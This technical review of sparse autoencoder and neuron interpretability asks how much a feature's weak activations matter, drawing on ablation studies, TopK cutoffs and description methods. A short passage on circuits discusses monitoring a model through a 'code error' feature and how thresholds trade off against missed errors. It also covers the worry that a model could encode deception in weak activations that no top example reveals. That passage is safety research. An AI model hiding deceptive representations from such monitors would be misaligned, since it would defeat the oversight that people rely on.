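The curve neuron passes the test for intensity, because its activation follows the shape of the drawing. The test is harder to run on text, but a partial version is possible. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, a researcher could start with the ambiguous phrase "the famous red bridge" and then add a city. If the activation jumps to near its maximum for San Francisco and falls to zero for Lisbon, the activation was tracking confidence. If the activation stays at the same middling level throughout a long, unambiguous article about Alcatraz, the related-concept reading is better.

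Overlap needs a little algebra. Suppose that the features really present in an input have strengths $a_j$. Putting the decoder's sum with these strengths into the encoder gives feature $i$ this score before ReLU:

$$z_i \approx \sum_j a_j\,(w_i \cdot d_j) + c_i$$

Ideally, $w_i \cdot d_j$ would be zero for every other feature $j$, but under superposition the directions can't all be at right angles. If an unrelated feature has a strength of 20 and an overlap of 0.1 with $w_i$, it adds 2 to the score. With an offset of −1.5, feature $i$ then has an activation of 0.5 even though its own concept is absent. An experimenter can check for this by subtracting the other feature's contribution and recomputing the score.

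Overlap between feature directions is hard to separate completely from relatedness in meaning. Templeton and colleagues find that features with similar directions consistently have related meanings. A weak activation on Alcatraz could therefore both come from overlap with an Alcatraz feature and reflect a related concept. The important question would then be whether later layers use that activation.

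*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* tests one feature in unusual detail. The feature helps a two-layer language model repeat words ending in *board*. For example, if *blackboard* has already appeared in a text, the feature is active when *black* appears again, and it raises the probability that *board* comes next. Nearly all of the feature's high activations fit this description, but many of its low activations don't.

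The paper tests two broader descriptions of the feature, and neither can explain the weak activations. The first is that the feature responds to any repeated pair of tokens, but in random repeated text it was active only when the pair ended in *board*. The second is that it responds whenever *board* is the likely next word, but it was inactive after a sentence about a student running fingernails on a *chalk*, where *board* is the obvious continuation. It became active when the researchers added an earlier mention of a chalkboard.

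The paper offers three explanations for the remaining mismatches. First, the automatic check for the pattern was too strict and missed loose versions of it in the examples at medium activation. Second, the dictionary may be too small, with about 16,000 features for a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary. A concept without its own feature would then appear as a combination of several others. The third explanation is overlap.

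Some evidence suggests that weak activations have different causes from strong ones. This feature gets its information from earlier tokens through attention, so the researchers could calculate how much each one contributed. Earlier *board* tokens accounted for most of the variation overall, and for more than 99.9% of it when the activation was above 5. For a feature that is active in questions beginning with *Which*, the share due to *Which* was over 50% overall and over 95% when the activation was above 2. Overlap would predict different causes for weak activations, but so would a second, unrecognised meaning.

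The evidence for faults in the dictionary is mixed. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, trained a dictionary on it, and found a counterpart to the Arabic feature. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, and the counterpart was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. At least some of the original's weak activations were therefore avoidable. But the network and the dictionary both changed, so either could be responsible. Training several dictionaries on one network would be a better test of the dictionary's role.

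Templeton and colleagues found that rounding weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse, and they expect very weak activations not to mean much. The small effect on reconstruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the reconstruction error is squared. Removing an activation of size $a$ adds roughly $a^2$ to the error, so removing one at a tenth of the maximum adds only about a hundredth as much as removing one at the maximum, even if the weaker activation is meaningful.

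The automatic test used to check a feature can itself be wrong. Another of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to DNA sequences, and all ten random examples above an activation of 6 were DNA. At lower activations, the test often found no DNA, partly because it missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or missing bases. The feature still responded to those sequences, so a researcher who trusted the test would have wrongly concluded that it was responding to something other than DNA.

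No single explanation covers all of these cases. Intensity explains the curve neuron well, while the cup detector was described wrongly. The most natural explanation for the Golden Gate Bridge feature's response to other landmarks is that they are related concepts, but we can't tell from the published scores how much of its remaining weak activity is noise. The transit feature's response to through-holes is harder to classify. It might be an accident of wording, or the feature might represent passing through something.

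### What a cutoff at zero hides

Because of ReLU, the curve neuron's activation is zero for both an opposing curve and a blank wall, although its values before ReLU are very different. Zero is the most common activation for almost every feature, so ReLU discards a lot of information.

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to be careful when interpreting a feature from its most negative inputs. First, the difference between −1 and −300 has no effect on the next layer, because ReLU sets both to zero. Second, the most negative images often make no sense to people. In InceptionV1's first layer, they look like the most positive images with the colours reversed, but in later layers the pairing seems arbitrary. People in an experiment could learn to predict one set from the other only for the first layer, so the curve neuron's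 clear opposite is not a good guide to later features.

Hamblin and colleagues look instead for images that push a neuron up and down at the same time. They estimate the contribution of each neuron in an earlier layer by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is how fast the target neuron's value changes with that activation. They then add up the positive contributions and the sizes of the negative ones separately:

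$$\text{value before ReLU} \approx E^+ - E^-$$

A neuron's value can be zero because it receives no excitation or inhibition ($0 - 0$) or because the two cancel ($50 - 50$). For the curve neuron, plain patches of colour produce almost none of either. Other images produce large amounts of both, and Hamblin and colleagues call these maximally tense images. Some contain a well-oriented curve in one place and an opposing curve in another. In others, excitation and inhibition come from the same spot, which is harder to interpret.

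In a tense image, the negative weights keep the neuron from activating when it shouldn't. A banana detector, for example, might need inhibition to keep it from responding to ducks' bills. The most negative images for neuron 3b:9 suggest that smooth, blurry patterns inhibit it. A large negative value is useless to the network, but the inhibition matters when these patterns appear with something that excites the neuron, because it keeps the activation moderate. A weak activation can therefore come from either a weak match or strong excitation that inhibition has mostly cancelled, and the activation alone doesn't show which.

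Overlap can also cause unrelated features to excite a neuron accidentally, and the network may need inhibition to cancel the effect. Both sums would then be large even though the image contains nothing relevant to the neuron. Hamblin and colleagues conclude that such images can mislead anyone who uses tension to find out what a feature means.

An SAE feature's zeros are also misleading. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) points out that activating examples don't show how reliably a feature is active on similar text. To find out, researchers have to start from the concept and check whether the feature is active.

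Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) did this for the features that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each concept. The bridge appeared too rarely to study. For the other three concepts, the highlighted features were mostly inactive in the snippets rated 9 or 10. The brain-science feature did not activate on any token of a passage about nerve fibres that fail to grow through scar tissue, and the tourist-attraction feature did not activate anywhere in a passage about Angkor Wat.

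Other features filled some of the gaps. One tends to be active close to the word *brain*, often where the original brain-science feature is inactive. Another responds to the history of tourist attractions and was active in every top-rated snippet about them. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, but they suggest that "brain sciences" is too broad a name for the brain-science feature. If the feature represents something narrower, its inactivity on the nerve-fibre passage is correct.

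### Thresholds that belong to the dictionary

A neuron's ReLU is part of the network, and later layers receive only what passes through it. By contrast, researchers add an SAE afterwards to describe the network's activations, so its cutoff doesn't affect how the network runs unless they feed the SAE's reconstruction back in.

SAEs use several kinds of cutoff. If $z_i$ is a feature's score before the cutoff, a ReLU dictionary keeps it whenever it is above zero. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature and keeps the full score above it:

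$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

TopK keeps only the $k$ highest scores on each token. A related method, BatchTopK, ranks the scores across a whole batch of tokens during training and then uses an estimated threshold. Suppose that three dictionaries give a feature identical scores, that the JumpReLU threshold is 1, and that a score of at least 1.5 is needed to reach the top $k$ on this token:

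| Score | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A plot of activations would begin just above 0 for the first dictionary. For the second, it would have a gap between 0 and 1, which could be mistaken for a threshold in the network. With TopK, the gap changes from token to token because it depends on how strongly the other features are present. The weak activations of the nuclear-weapons feature come from a TopK dictionary, so each was stronger than the activations of nearly all of the 6,144 features on the same token. Activations too weak to rank that high were not recorded.

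Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested how fragile this kind of cutoff is by training TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and checking whether the features active on a text stayed active after a paraphrase. Features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. A feature can become inactive even if its own score doesn't change, if the scores of a few other features rise slightly above it.

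One might expect a dictionary that keeps more features per token to be more forgiving, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rare features:

| Features kept per token | Rare features still active after a paraphrase | Tokens with a near-tie at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 27% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 54% |

A larger $k$ moves the cutoff down to where scores are more crowded, so more features are close to it. Reconstruction improved over the same range, and the total number of features in the dictionary made little difference. A feature that represents a particular word should stop activating when a paraphrase removes that word, so not every disappearance is a fault. Some features also drop out because their scores fall below zero rather than because other features outscore them. Still, common features were much more stable on the same paraphrases.

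If a feature suddenly becomes active as a text changes, the jump may come only from the dictionary's cutoff. One can check this by plotting the score before the cutoff is applied, or the projection of the network's activations onto the feature's direction $d_i$. If that quantity changes smoothly while the recorded activation jumps, the jump is not a threshold in the network's representation.

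## How much of a feature's influence comes from its strongest activations?

A feature's weak activations greatly outnumber its strong ones, and its label usually fits them less well. This matters less if weak activations hardly change the network's output. Researchers at Anthropic have argued that the strongest activations have the most impact, while an ablation study of an image classifier found that strong activations account for only a small part of a neuron's total effect. Both can be true, because strong activations can each have a large effect but be too rare to contribute much to the total.

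### The argument for strong activations

Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried that a feature's weakest activations are less specific, because they think the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Bricken and colleagues had made the same argument about their one-layer model, where features affect the logits almost linearly.

In a deeper model, later layers can amplify a feature, leave it unused or cancel it. Bricken and colleagues still expect larger activations to have larger effects, partly because a transformer has many linear paths from one layer to the output. They add that this must hold for sufficiently small activations, since a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. But this doesn't establish how small the activations must be, and a feature's strongest activations are the least likely to be small enough.

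Task performance is a better guide than reconstruction error, which is the basis for the claim that weak activations can be rounded to zero with little harm. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) kept the largest entries of the activation vectors inside each MLP block and set the rest to zero. They looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model kept at least 99% of its original performance. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that writes by gradually filling in masked text, they could zero 68% of the neurons' outputs on average. They could generally zero a larger share in larger models.

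This shows that small activations are often dispensable, but it compares different neurons on the same input. A neuron that never exceeds 0.5 could lose even its strongest activations, while one that usually sits around 5 could keep nearly all of its activations. The result doesn't show that the lower part of each neuron's own range is dispensable.

### Weighting each activation by its size

If a feature's effect is proportional to its activation, we can estimate how much each part of its activation range contributes without ablating anything. We multiply each activation level by how often it occurs and plot the result. This is called an expected-value plot because the area under it is the feature's average activation.

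Researchers studying the curve neuron in InceptionV1 used this plot because strong activations were too rare to see on an ordinary frequency plot. When they weighted each case by its activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Labelling errors probably do explain part of this, since the labeller missed some faint curves.

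Bricken and colleagues made the same plot for their Arabic feature and found that most of its summed activation came from text in Arabic script, which makes its many weak activations on other text less of a concern. The result also suggests that the Golden Gate Bridge feature could be judged more fairly, as one LessWrong commenter proposed, by dividing its summed activation on text about the bridge by its summed activation on all text.

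The weighting favours strong activations only moderately. If activations follow an exponential distribution, as the curve neuron's do above zero, the strongest 19% of active cases contribute half of the summed activation. The activation level that contributes most to the sum is the mean, which is far below any activation in a list of top examples.

An expected-value plot can also underestimate the influence of the strongest activations. InceptionV1 contains max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small patch of the image, so a weak activation next to a strong one has no effect.

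### Ablating every channel of ResNet-50

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured effects directly. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier made up of channels, each of which applies the same neuron at every position in the image. They set one channel at a time to zero and ran the network on ImageNet's validation images. For each image $x$ and channel $k$, they calculated an impact:

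$$I_k(x) = \frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

$\Delta\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy with the channel minus the accuracy without it, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy. $\Delta L$ is the same difference for the loss. A positive impact means the channel helped the network classify the image.

They then ranked the images by the channel's average activation and calculated its Top Impact, which is the share of the total impact that comes from the highest-ranked fraction $\beta$ of images:

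$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I_k(x)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would have a Top Impact of 10%. These are the averages across channels:

| Images counted | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
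| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The first two rows match existing description methods. MILAN, which trains a network to write descriptions, uses a neuron's top 15 images, and CLIP-Dissect uses its top 100. The top 100 images account for only 1.5% of the impact. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that a description should cover the whole range of activations, and they propose describing each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts.

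But the same numbers also support Bricken and colleagues. The top 100 images have more than seven times their proportional share of the impact, and each has, on average, about 17 times as much impact as an image in the bottom half. Oikarinen and Weng's description of the impact as spread quite evenly across inputs is fair for the first layer, but in the last group of layers a tenth of the images account for nearly 40% of it.

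The ranking method may partly explain the low concentration in the first layer. Early channels respond to simple patterns such as edges, which almost every photograph contains. Averaging over the whole image also dilutes a strong response in one corner, so an image can contain one of a channel's strongest activations and still rank in the middle.

### Do many tiny effects inflate the total?

Top Impact adds up absolute values, so effects in opposite directions can't cancel. Suppose a channel improves the network's output by 1 unit on each of its top 100 images. On each of the other 49,900 images, it helps or harms by 0.01 units at random. The top 100 supply only 17% of the absolute total, because the small effects add up to 499 units. When the signs are kept, the small effects nearly cancel, so the top 100 supply almost all of the channel's net benefit.

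The absolute total measures how much a neuron changes the output, and the net total measures how much it helps, so neither is right for every purpose. If the neuron that responds to both snow and dogs helped with pictures of snow and did equal harm on pictures of dogs, its net total would be zero, although it clearly influences the output. I_k also gives some small changes a lot of weight. When the network scores two classes almost equally, a slight change in those scores can change its answer, and the accuracy half of the impact counts this like any other changed answer.

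Setting a channel to zero may spread the effect across more images. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compares zero-ablation with several alternatives, including replacing the activation with the neuron's average or most common value. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 on 99% of images and 5 on the other 1%, and the effect is proportional to how much ablation changes the activation. The strongest 1% of images then account for 4.8% of the total effect under zero-ablation, but all of it if the activation is replaced with its most common value, 1.

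Zero-ablation measures the effect of removing the channel entirely, while replacing its activation with the average measures what its variation contributes. A description of what activates a neuron is mainly about that variation. Oikarinen and Weng use the average as a baseline when they score descriptions but not when they calculate Top Impact, so repeating the experiment with that baseline would be useful.

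### Frequency times effect

The arguments for and against strong activations fit together once we separate how often an activation occurs from what it does. If $p(a)$ is the frequency of activation $a$ and $E(a)$ is the average size of its effect, the share of influence that comes from activations above a cutoff $t$ is

$$\text{share}(t) = \frac{\int_t^\infty p(a)\,E(a)\,da}{\int_0^\infty p(a)\,E(a)\,da}$$

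For exponentially distributed activations, the answer depends only on the shape of $E(a)$. Let $q$ be the fraction of active inputs above the cutoff. If the effect is the same whenever the feature is active, the share is just $q$. If the effect is proportional to activation, the share is

$$q\left(1 + \ln\tfrac{1}{q}\right)$$

and if it grows with the square of activation, the share is

$$q\left(1 + \ln\tfrac{1}{q} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln^2\tfrac{1}{q}\right)$$

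The strongest 1% of active inputs therefore supply 1%, 5.6% or 16% of the influence. If the feature has no effect until its activation reaches the level of that top 1%, those inputs supply all of it. Measuring thresholds by steering is one way to check whether a feature behaves like this.

We can put these predictions next to the ResNet-50 averages:

| Strongest inputs | Constant effect | Proportional effect | Squared effect | ResNet-50, measured |
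|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.27% | 1.3% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2% | 9.8% | 25% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 33% | 60% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 97% | 77.5% |

The measured numbers are surprisingly close to the proportional column, so the main evidence against relying on top examples is about what one would expect if larger activations had proportionally larger effects. The match is probably partly luck. The measured column is an average over many channels, whose activations needn't be exponential, and the first layer is closer to the constant column. Even under the proportional rule, the top 20 of 10,000 active inputs would supply only 1.4% of the influence, which is too little to justify a description based on those 20 alone.

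For sparse features, the percentages should refer only to inputs on which the feature is active. Ablating an SAE feature changes nothing on tokens where it is inactive. If a feature is active on one token in 3,500, the top 0.03% of all tokens would include every token on which it is active, and its Top Impact would be 100% regardless of whether its strong or weak activations mattered more.

Researchers can test the constant column by removing all information about activation strength. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues that a full account of a feature must either explain how strongly it activates or show that the strength doesn't matter. In the test it describes, each unit has a cutoff and can output only the average of its activations above the cutoff or the average of those below. If the model performs as well as before, its performance didn't depend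 on the removed information.

A related experiment suggests that activation strength carries information. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries whose features could only be 0 or 1. The features became easier to interpret, but reconstruction error rose, and more features were active extremely often and had no clear meaning. After Quirke and colleagues adjusted the interpretability scores for how often features were active, ordinary dictionaries scored slightly higher. Reconstruction error doesn't measure the model's behaviour, so this experiment doesn't show how much the model itself uses activation strength.

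### When the same activation has different effects

So far $E(a)$ has been an average, but the effect of an activation also depends on the context. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, estimate the effect of an ablation from the gradient, which gives the model's local sensitivity to a feature. Let $a$ be the feature's activation on a prompt and $s$ the change in the output per unit of activation. For a feature at a single position, their formula comes down to

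$$\text{average effect of ablation} \approx -\big(\text{mean}(a)\,\text{mean}(s) + \text{cov}(a, s)\big)$$

If sensitivity is unrelated to activation, their covariance is zero and each activation counts in proportion to its size, as in an expected-value plot. The strongest activations count for more than that if the output is more sensitive when the feature is strong, and for less if the effect levels off. A feature with a large average activation can have almost no average effect if its sensitivity is close to zero.

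In one example from Guo and colleagues, Google's language model Gemma-2-9B is given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and assigns *Turkish* a probability of 34.9%. When they ablated the feature that a standard statistical method had ranked as most important for the task, the probability barely changed. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, even though this changed the model's activations by only a quarter as much. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't show that it is typical.

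The gradient is only exact for very small changes, but it worked fairly well for complete ablations. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, it correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect. A simple regression of the output on the feature's activation got the sign right in only 17–35% of cases. Calculating shares would require a good estimate of the effect's size, which a correct sign doesn't guarantee.

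### Removing the weak activations of SAE features

The most direct test for SAEs is to remove weak activations and see how much worse the model gets. The forum post *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* describes such a test in Pythia-70M. It replaces the residual stream after one layer with an SAE's reconstruction, and compares four rules for deciding which activations to drop:

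- the lowest few on each token
- those below a chosen percentage of the feature's maximum
- those below a chosen percentile of the feature's own activations
- those below one fixed value for all features

The fixed value worked best. It halved the average number of active features per token and raised the model's loss only modestly, by about 0.08. That increase corresponds to multiplying the probability of the correct next token by about 0.92, on geometric average.

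But removing the weak activations still did some harm, and the post uses this to test whether they are just noise. If they only helped the SAE reproduce meaningless detail, removing them should worsen the reconstruction without harming the model's predictions. Instead, both got worse to a similar degree.

The fixed value beat the two rules based on a feature's own range. Some features have average activations ten times larger than others. The result suggests that an activation's absolute size is a better guide to its importance than its position within the feature's range, so a middling activation of one feature may matter more than a top example of another.

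*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) comes closer to an ablation by activation band. Researchers ablated features of Gemma-2-2B that are tied to a single token and compared each one with random features from the same dictionary that had similar activations at the same positions. Ablating the single-token features did more damage to the logits. The researchers scored this difference from 0, meaning no consistent difference, to 1, meaning the single-token feature did more damage every time. When they split the comparisons into quarters by activation, the score was 0.27–0.43 in the weakest quarter and 0.69–0.83 in the strongest.

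Even the weakest quarter therefore contains effects that size alone can't explain, and the difference is clearer in the top quarter. But the score measures how consistent the difference is, not how large. Each quarter also pools comparisons from many features, so the scores don't show what share of one feature's influence comes from each part of its range.

### Weak activations in circuits

Weak activations may matter more for some uses than for others. Robert Aizi's forum critique *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* contrasts steering with monitoring. Someone who steers a model by clamping a feature at 10 times its maximum needs to know only what the feature does at high values. But shutting a model down whenever its "code error" feature becomes active would cause too many false alarms, because the feature is also active on many things that aren't code errors. Raising the alarm's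 threshold would let some real errors through.

The commenter on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* who wanted larger activations to count for more still worried about circuits, groups of features that work together across layers. If weak activations of the code-error feature help with other computations, ablating the feature will damage those computations too. One way to limit such damage is to ablate a neuron only when its activation lies in the range for one concept, as Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) do in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*.

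The commenter also raised the more troubling possibility that a model could represent deception through weak activations of several features at once. None of those features' top examples would mention deception. The commenter cited an Anthropic experiment as evidence against this in the case of code errors. When researchers ablated the code-error feature and gave the model code with a bug, the model predicted the output of working code. A single feature seems to have carried most of the information in that case.

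Weak activations can have a large combined effect if they push in the same direction. Suppose 300 features are active on a token, 10 of them at 10 and 290 at 0.5, and a later neuron gives each a weight of 1 or −1. If all the weights are positive, the weak features add 145 to the neuron's input and the strong ones add 100. If the signs are random, the weak features' contributions mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 8.5 in size, compared with about 32 for the strong ones. Ablating one weak feature at a time changes the input by only 0.5 in either case, so the size of the change doesn't show whether the weak features add up or cancel.

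### Massive activations distort the ranking

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan show that many of the largest ablation effects come from the way the dictionary represents the model's activations. A large effect is therefore weaker evidence of a feature's importance than has been assumed so far. Language models often produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens. They help attention heads direct attention to those tokens, and they are often much the same regardless of the text. They can make a single direction account for 70–99.9% of the variance in a middle layer.

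One SAE feature pointing in that direction would be enough to represent it. But a TopK dictionary restricts how many features are active, not how strong they are, so several badly aligned features can do the job equally well. Suppose that the network's activation is 100 in the dominant direction and 0 in another. Two features could rebuild it as

$$250\,(0.2,\ 0.98) + 250\,(0.2,\ -0.98) = (100,\ 0)$$

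Each feature has a very high activation, but nearly all of it cancels. Ablating the first feature leaves $(50, -245)$. This is a huge change in a direction where the network had nothing, so the model's predictions get worse.

To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature's contribution outside the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage from ablating the whole feature. Most of the damage therefore came from upsetting the cancellation rather than from losing the dominant signal.

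They also trained dictionaries from different random starting points and checked whether the same features appeared. In the five models with the clearest problem, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another dictionary, compared with the 19 to 27 expected for 50 features picked at random.

The problem affects only some models and dictionaries. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have a less dominant direction, and about 90% of their top 50 features reappeared. ReLU dictionaries with a penalty on activation size, like the one defined earlier, also didn't have the problem in any model tested. Two activations of 250 incur a larger penalty than one of 100, so training discourages using the two where the one would do.

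For dictionaries that have this problem, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterward. Between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then reappear in another dictionary. Leaving out of the ranking any features that partly align with that direction works about as well and doesn't require retraining. Without one of these corrections, anyone who adds up ablation effects to find where a model's important activations lie may mostly be measuring broken cancellations.

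## Do methods that use the whole range describe and control features better?

Some newer methods use a feature's whole activation range instead of only its top examples. They either produce a description meant to hold at every activation level, or edit a feature only when its activation lies in a chosen range. The descriptions predict weak activations better, but the improvement is often small and some are too vague to be useful. The edits do far less damage to a model's general language ability than switching off whole neurons, but they are less reliable at removing one concept without harming others.

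### A neuron as a weighted sum of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng, who ablated every channel of ResNet-50, describe a neuron with a formula instead of a phrase. Their Linear Explanations predict the activation on an image $x$ as

$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present, $w_i$ is the amount that the concept adds, and $b$ is a constant. For one ResNet-50 neuron, the formula is 2.45 × *decapod crustacean* + 1.30 × *wind instrument* + 0.47. A clear picture of a crab should therefore produce an activation of about 2.9, a clarinet about 1.8, and a picture of neither about 0.5. Two methods that rely on top images, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN, describe the same neuron as "lobster" and "human hands".

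The method has these steps:

1. Run the dataset's validation images through the network and record the neuron's average activation on each one.
2. Find the probability of each concept in each image. These can come from the dataset's own labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image.
3. On 70% of the images, fit the activation as a weighted sum of all the concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
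4. Build a shorter formula by adding one concept at a time, up to ten. Each must raise the correlation between predicted and true activations by more than 0.02 on another 10% of the images.
5. Use the formula to predict the activations on the remaining 20%, and calculate the correlation again.

The last step uses all the remaining images, not just those that activate the neuron strongly. A different version of SigLIP supplies the probabilities for this test. If the same model were used for both the formula and the test, its errors on a concept could affect both in the same way and inflate the score.

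Neuron 136 is a real neuron that behaves like the invented snow-and-dog feature. Oikarinen and Weng divided its activation range into eight equal bands and plotted which classes of image appeared in each. Snow and skiing dominate the high bands, and dogs appear lower down. The formula for this neuron begins with 2.78 × *snowmobile* + 2.60 × *ski* + 1.97 × *sled*. The methods that rely on top images miss the dogs. Neuron 140 is a milder case. It responds mostly to birds, but to different kinds at different activation levels, so its top images would suggest roughly the right category.

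CLIP-Dissect did best of the methods based on top images. These are the average correlations for neurons near the end of four networks:

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear Explanations, labels | Linear Explanations, SigLIP | Concepts per formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 4.4–4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 4.3–4.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.8–2.0 |
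| ViT-L/32 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.5 |

CLIP-Dissect gives only one concept per neuron, so Linear Explanations might do better because they can use more. The two vision transformers (the ViT rows) suggest this isn't the whole reason, since their formulas average two concepts or fewer and still score about twice as high or more. But the Linear Explanations method also chooses its concepts by the same measure the test uses, which CLIP-Dissect doesn't. When Oikarinen and Weng ran the test with a model from a different family, the SigLIP score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, while CLIP-Dissect scored 0.17.

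Even at a correlation of 0.38, the formula accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activation. A harder test replaces the neuron's activation with the predicted value and measures how much the network's loss changes. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always using the neuron's average. The best Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short explanation. Their method ignores where in the image a concept appears, which makes early layers harder to describe.

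Another method, Clustered Compositional Explanations (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023), describes each part of the range separately. It groups a neuron's activations into five bands and finds a logical combination of concepts for each, such as "cat OR dog". For neuron 136, this could put dogs and snow in different bands. Oikarinen and Weng object that 15 concepts per neuron, combined in complicated ways, are hard to understand. They believe their own shorter formulas are about as complete, but they don't include the banded method in their score tables.

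A weighted sum is also limited, because it assumes that the effects of concepts add together. If an image shows dogs pulling a sled, the formula adds the weight for dogs to the weight for sleds, even if the neuron responds no more strongly to the two together than to the sled alone. A logical formula for each band doesn't have to make this assumption.

### Descriptions of SAE features

Linear Explanations differ from older methods in several ways. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* tests the effect of the choice of examples separately. Llama 3.1 70B describes each SAE feature from 40 short passages on which the feature is active. These are the top examples, a random sample of all active passages, or a sample from each tenth of the activation distribution.

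The paper tests the descriptions of more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B on active passages from the whole range and an equal number of inactive ones. Besides detection and fuzzing, it uses an embedding test, in which a small model converts the description and the passages into vectors. The score is high if the active passages are closer to the description than the inactive ones are. These are the median scores:

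| Examples used to write the description | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random active examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Examples from every tenth | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (another feature's description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling across the range raises the fuzzing score by 4 points and the detection score by 2, but using only top examples gives a higher score on the embedding test. Showing the describing model 40 examples instead of 10 improves scores by a similar amount. Scores vary much more between features. With top examples, the middle half of the fuzzing scores runs from 0.64 to 0.83.

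The medians hide a trade-off. Every kind of description gets less accurate as activation weakens, but those written from top examples get worse faster. They are better, however, at ruling out passages on which the feature is inactive. A narrow description tends to have low specificity, because the feature is also active on things it leaves out, but high sensitivity, because the feature is usually active on what it does cover. (The paper uses these two words roughly the other way round, since it treats the description as a detector of the feature.)

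Two features show how descriptions based on either the top examples or the whole range can fail. Llama wrote from one feature's top examples that it represents a buffer, meaning something that separates or protects. The description from the whole range added *buff*, *buffs* and *Buffy*, the television character, which raised the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature seems to respond partly to a string of letters, and its strongest examples also happen to share a meaning.

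For the other feature, the description based on the top examples was about food, leftovers and eating, and it scored 0.89 on both tests. The whole-range description was about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and it scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than guessing. The tests covered every part of the range, so the food description must have fitted many of the weaker examples too, but Llama couldn't find that pattern in a mixed sample.

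The tests may also score broad descriptions too highly, because half of their passages activate the feature. A description that fits 90% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones would be right 92.5% of the time on such a test. But if the feature is active in one in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, fewer than 2% of the passages that fit the description there would activate it.

Part of the difficulty is that the description is a single phrase. Giving Llama the activation of each marked token improved the scores by only about a point. A phrase that covers both *buffer* and *Buffy* doesn't show which one activates the feature more, whereas a Linear Explanation does, because each concept has its own weight.

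### Similar text that doesn't activate the feature

Tian and colleagues measure a feature's sensitivity without writing a description of the feature. They collect 15 passages that activate the feature, keep ten tokens on either side of the active one, and have GPT-4.1 mini write ten similar texts. The score is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, also giving the model a description made its texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think this was because the descriptions were sometimes too general.

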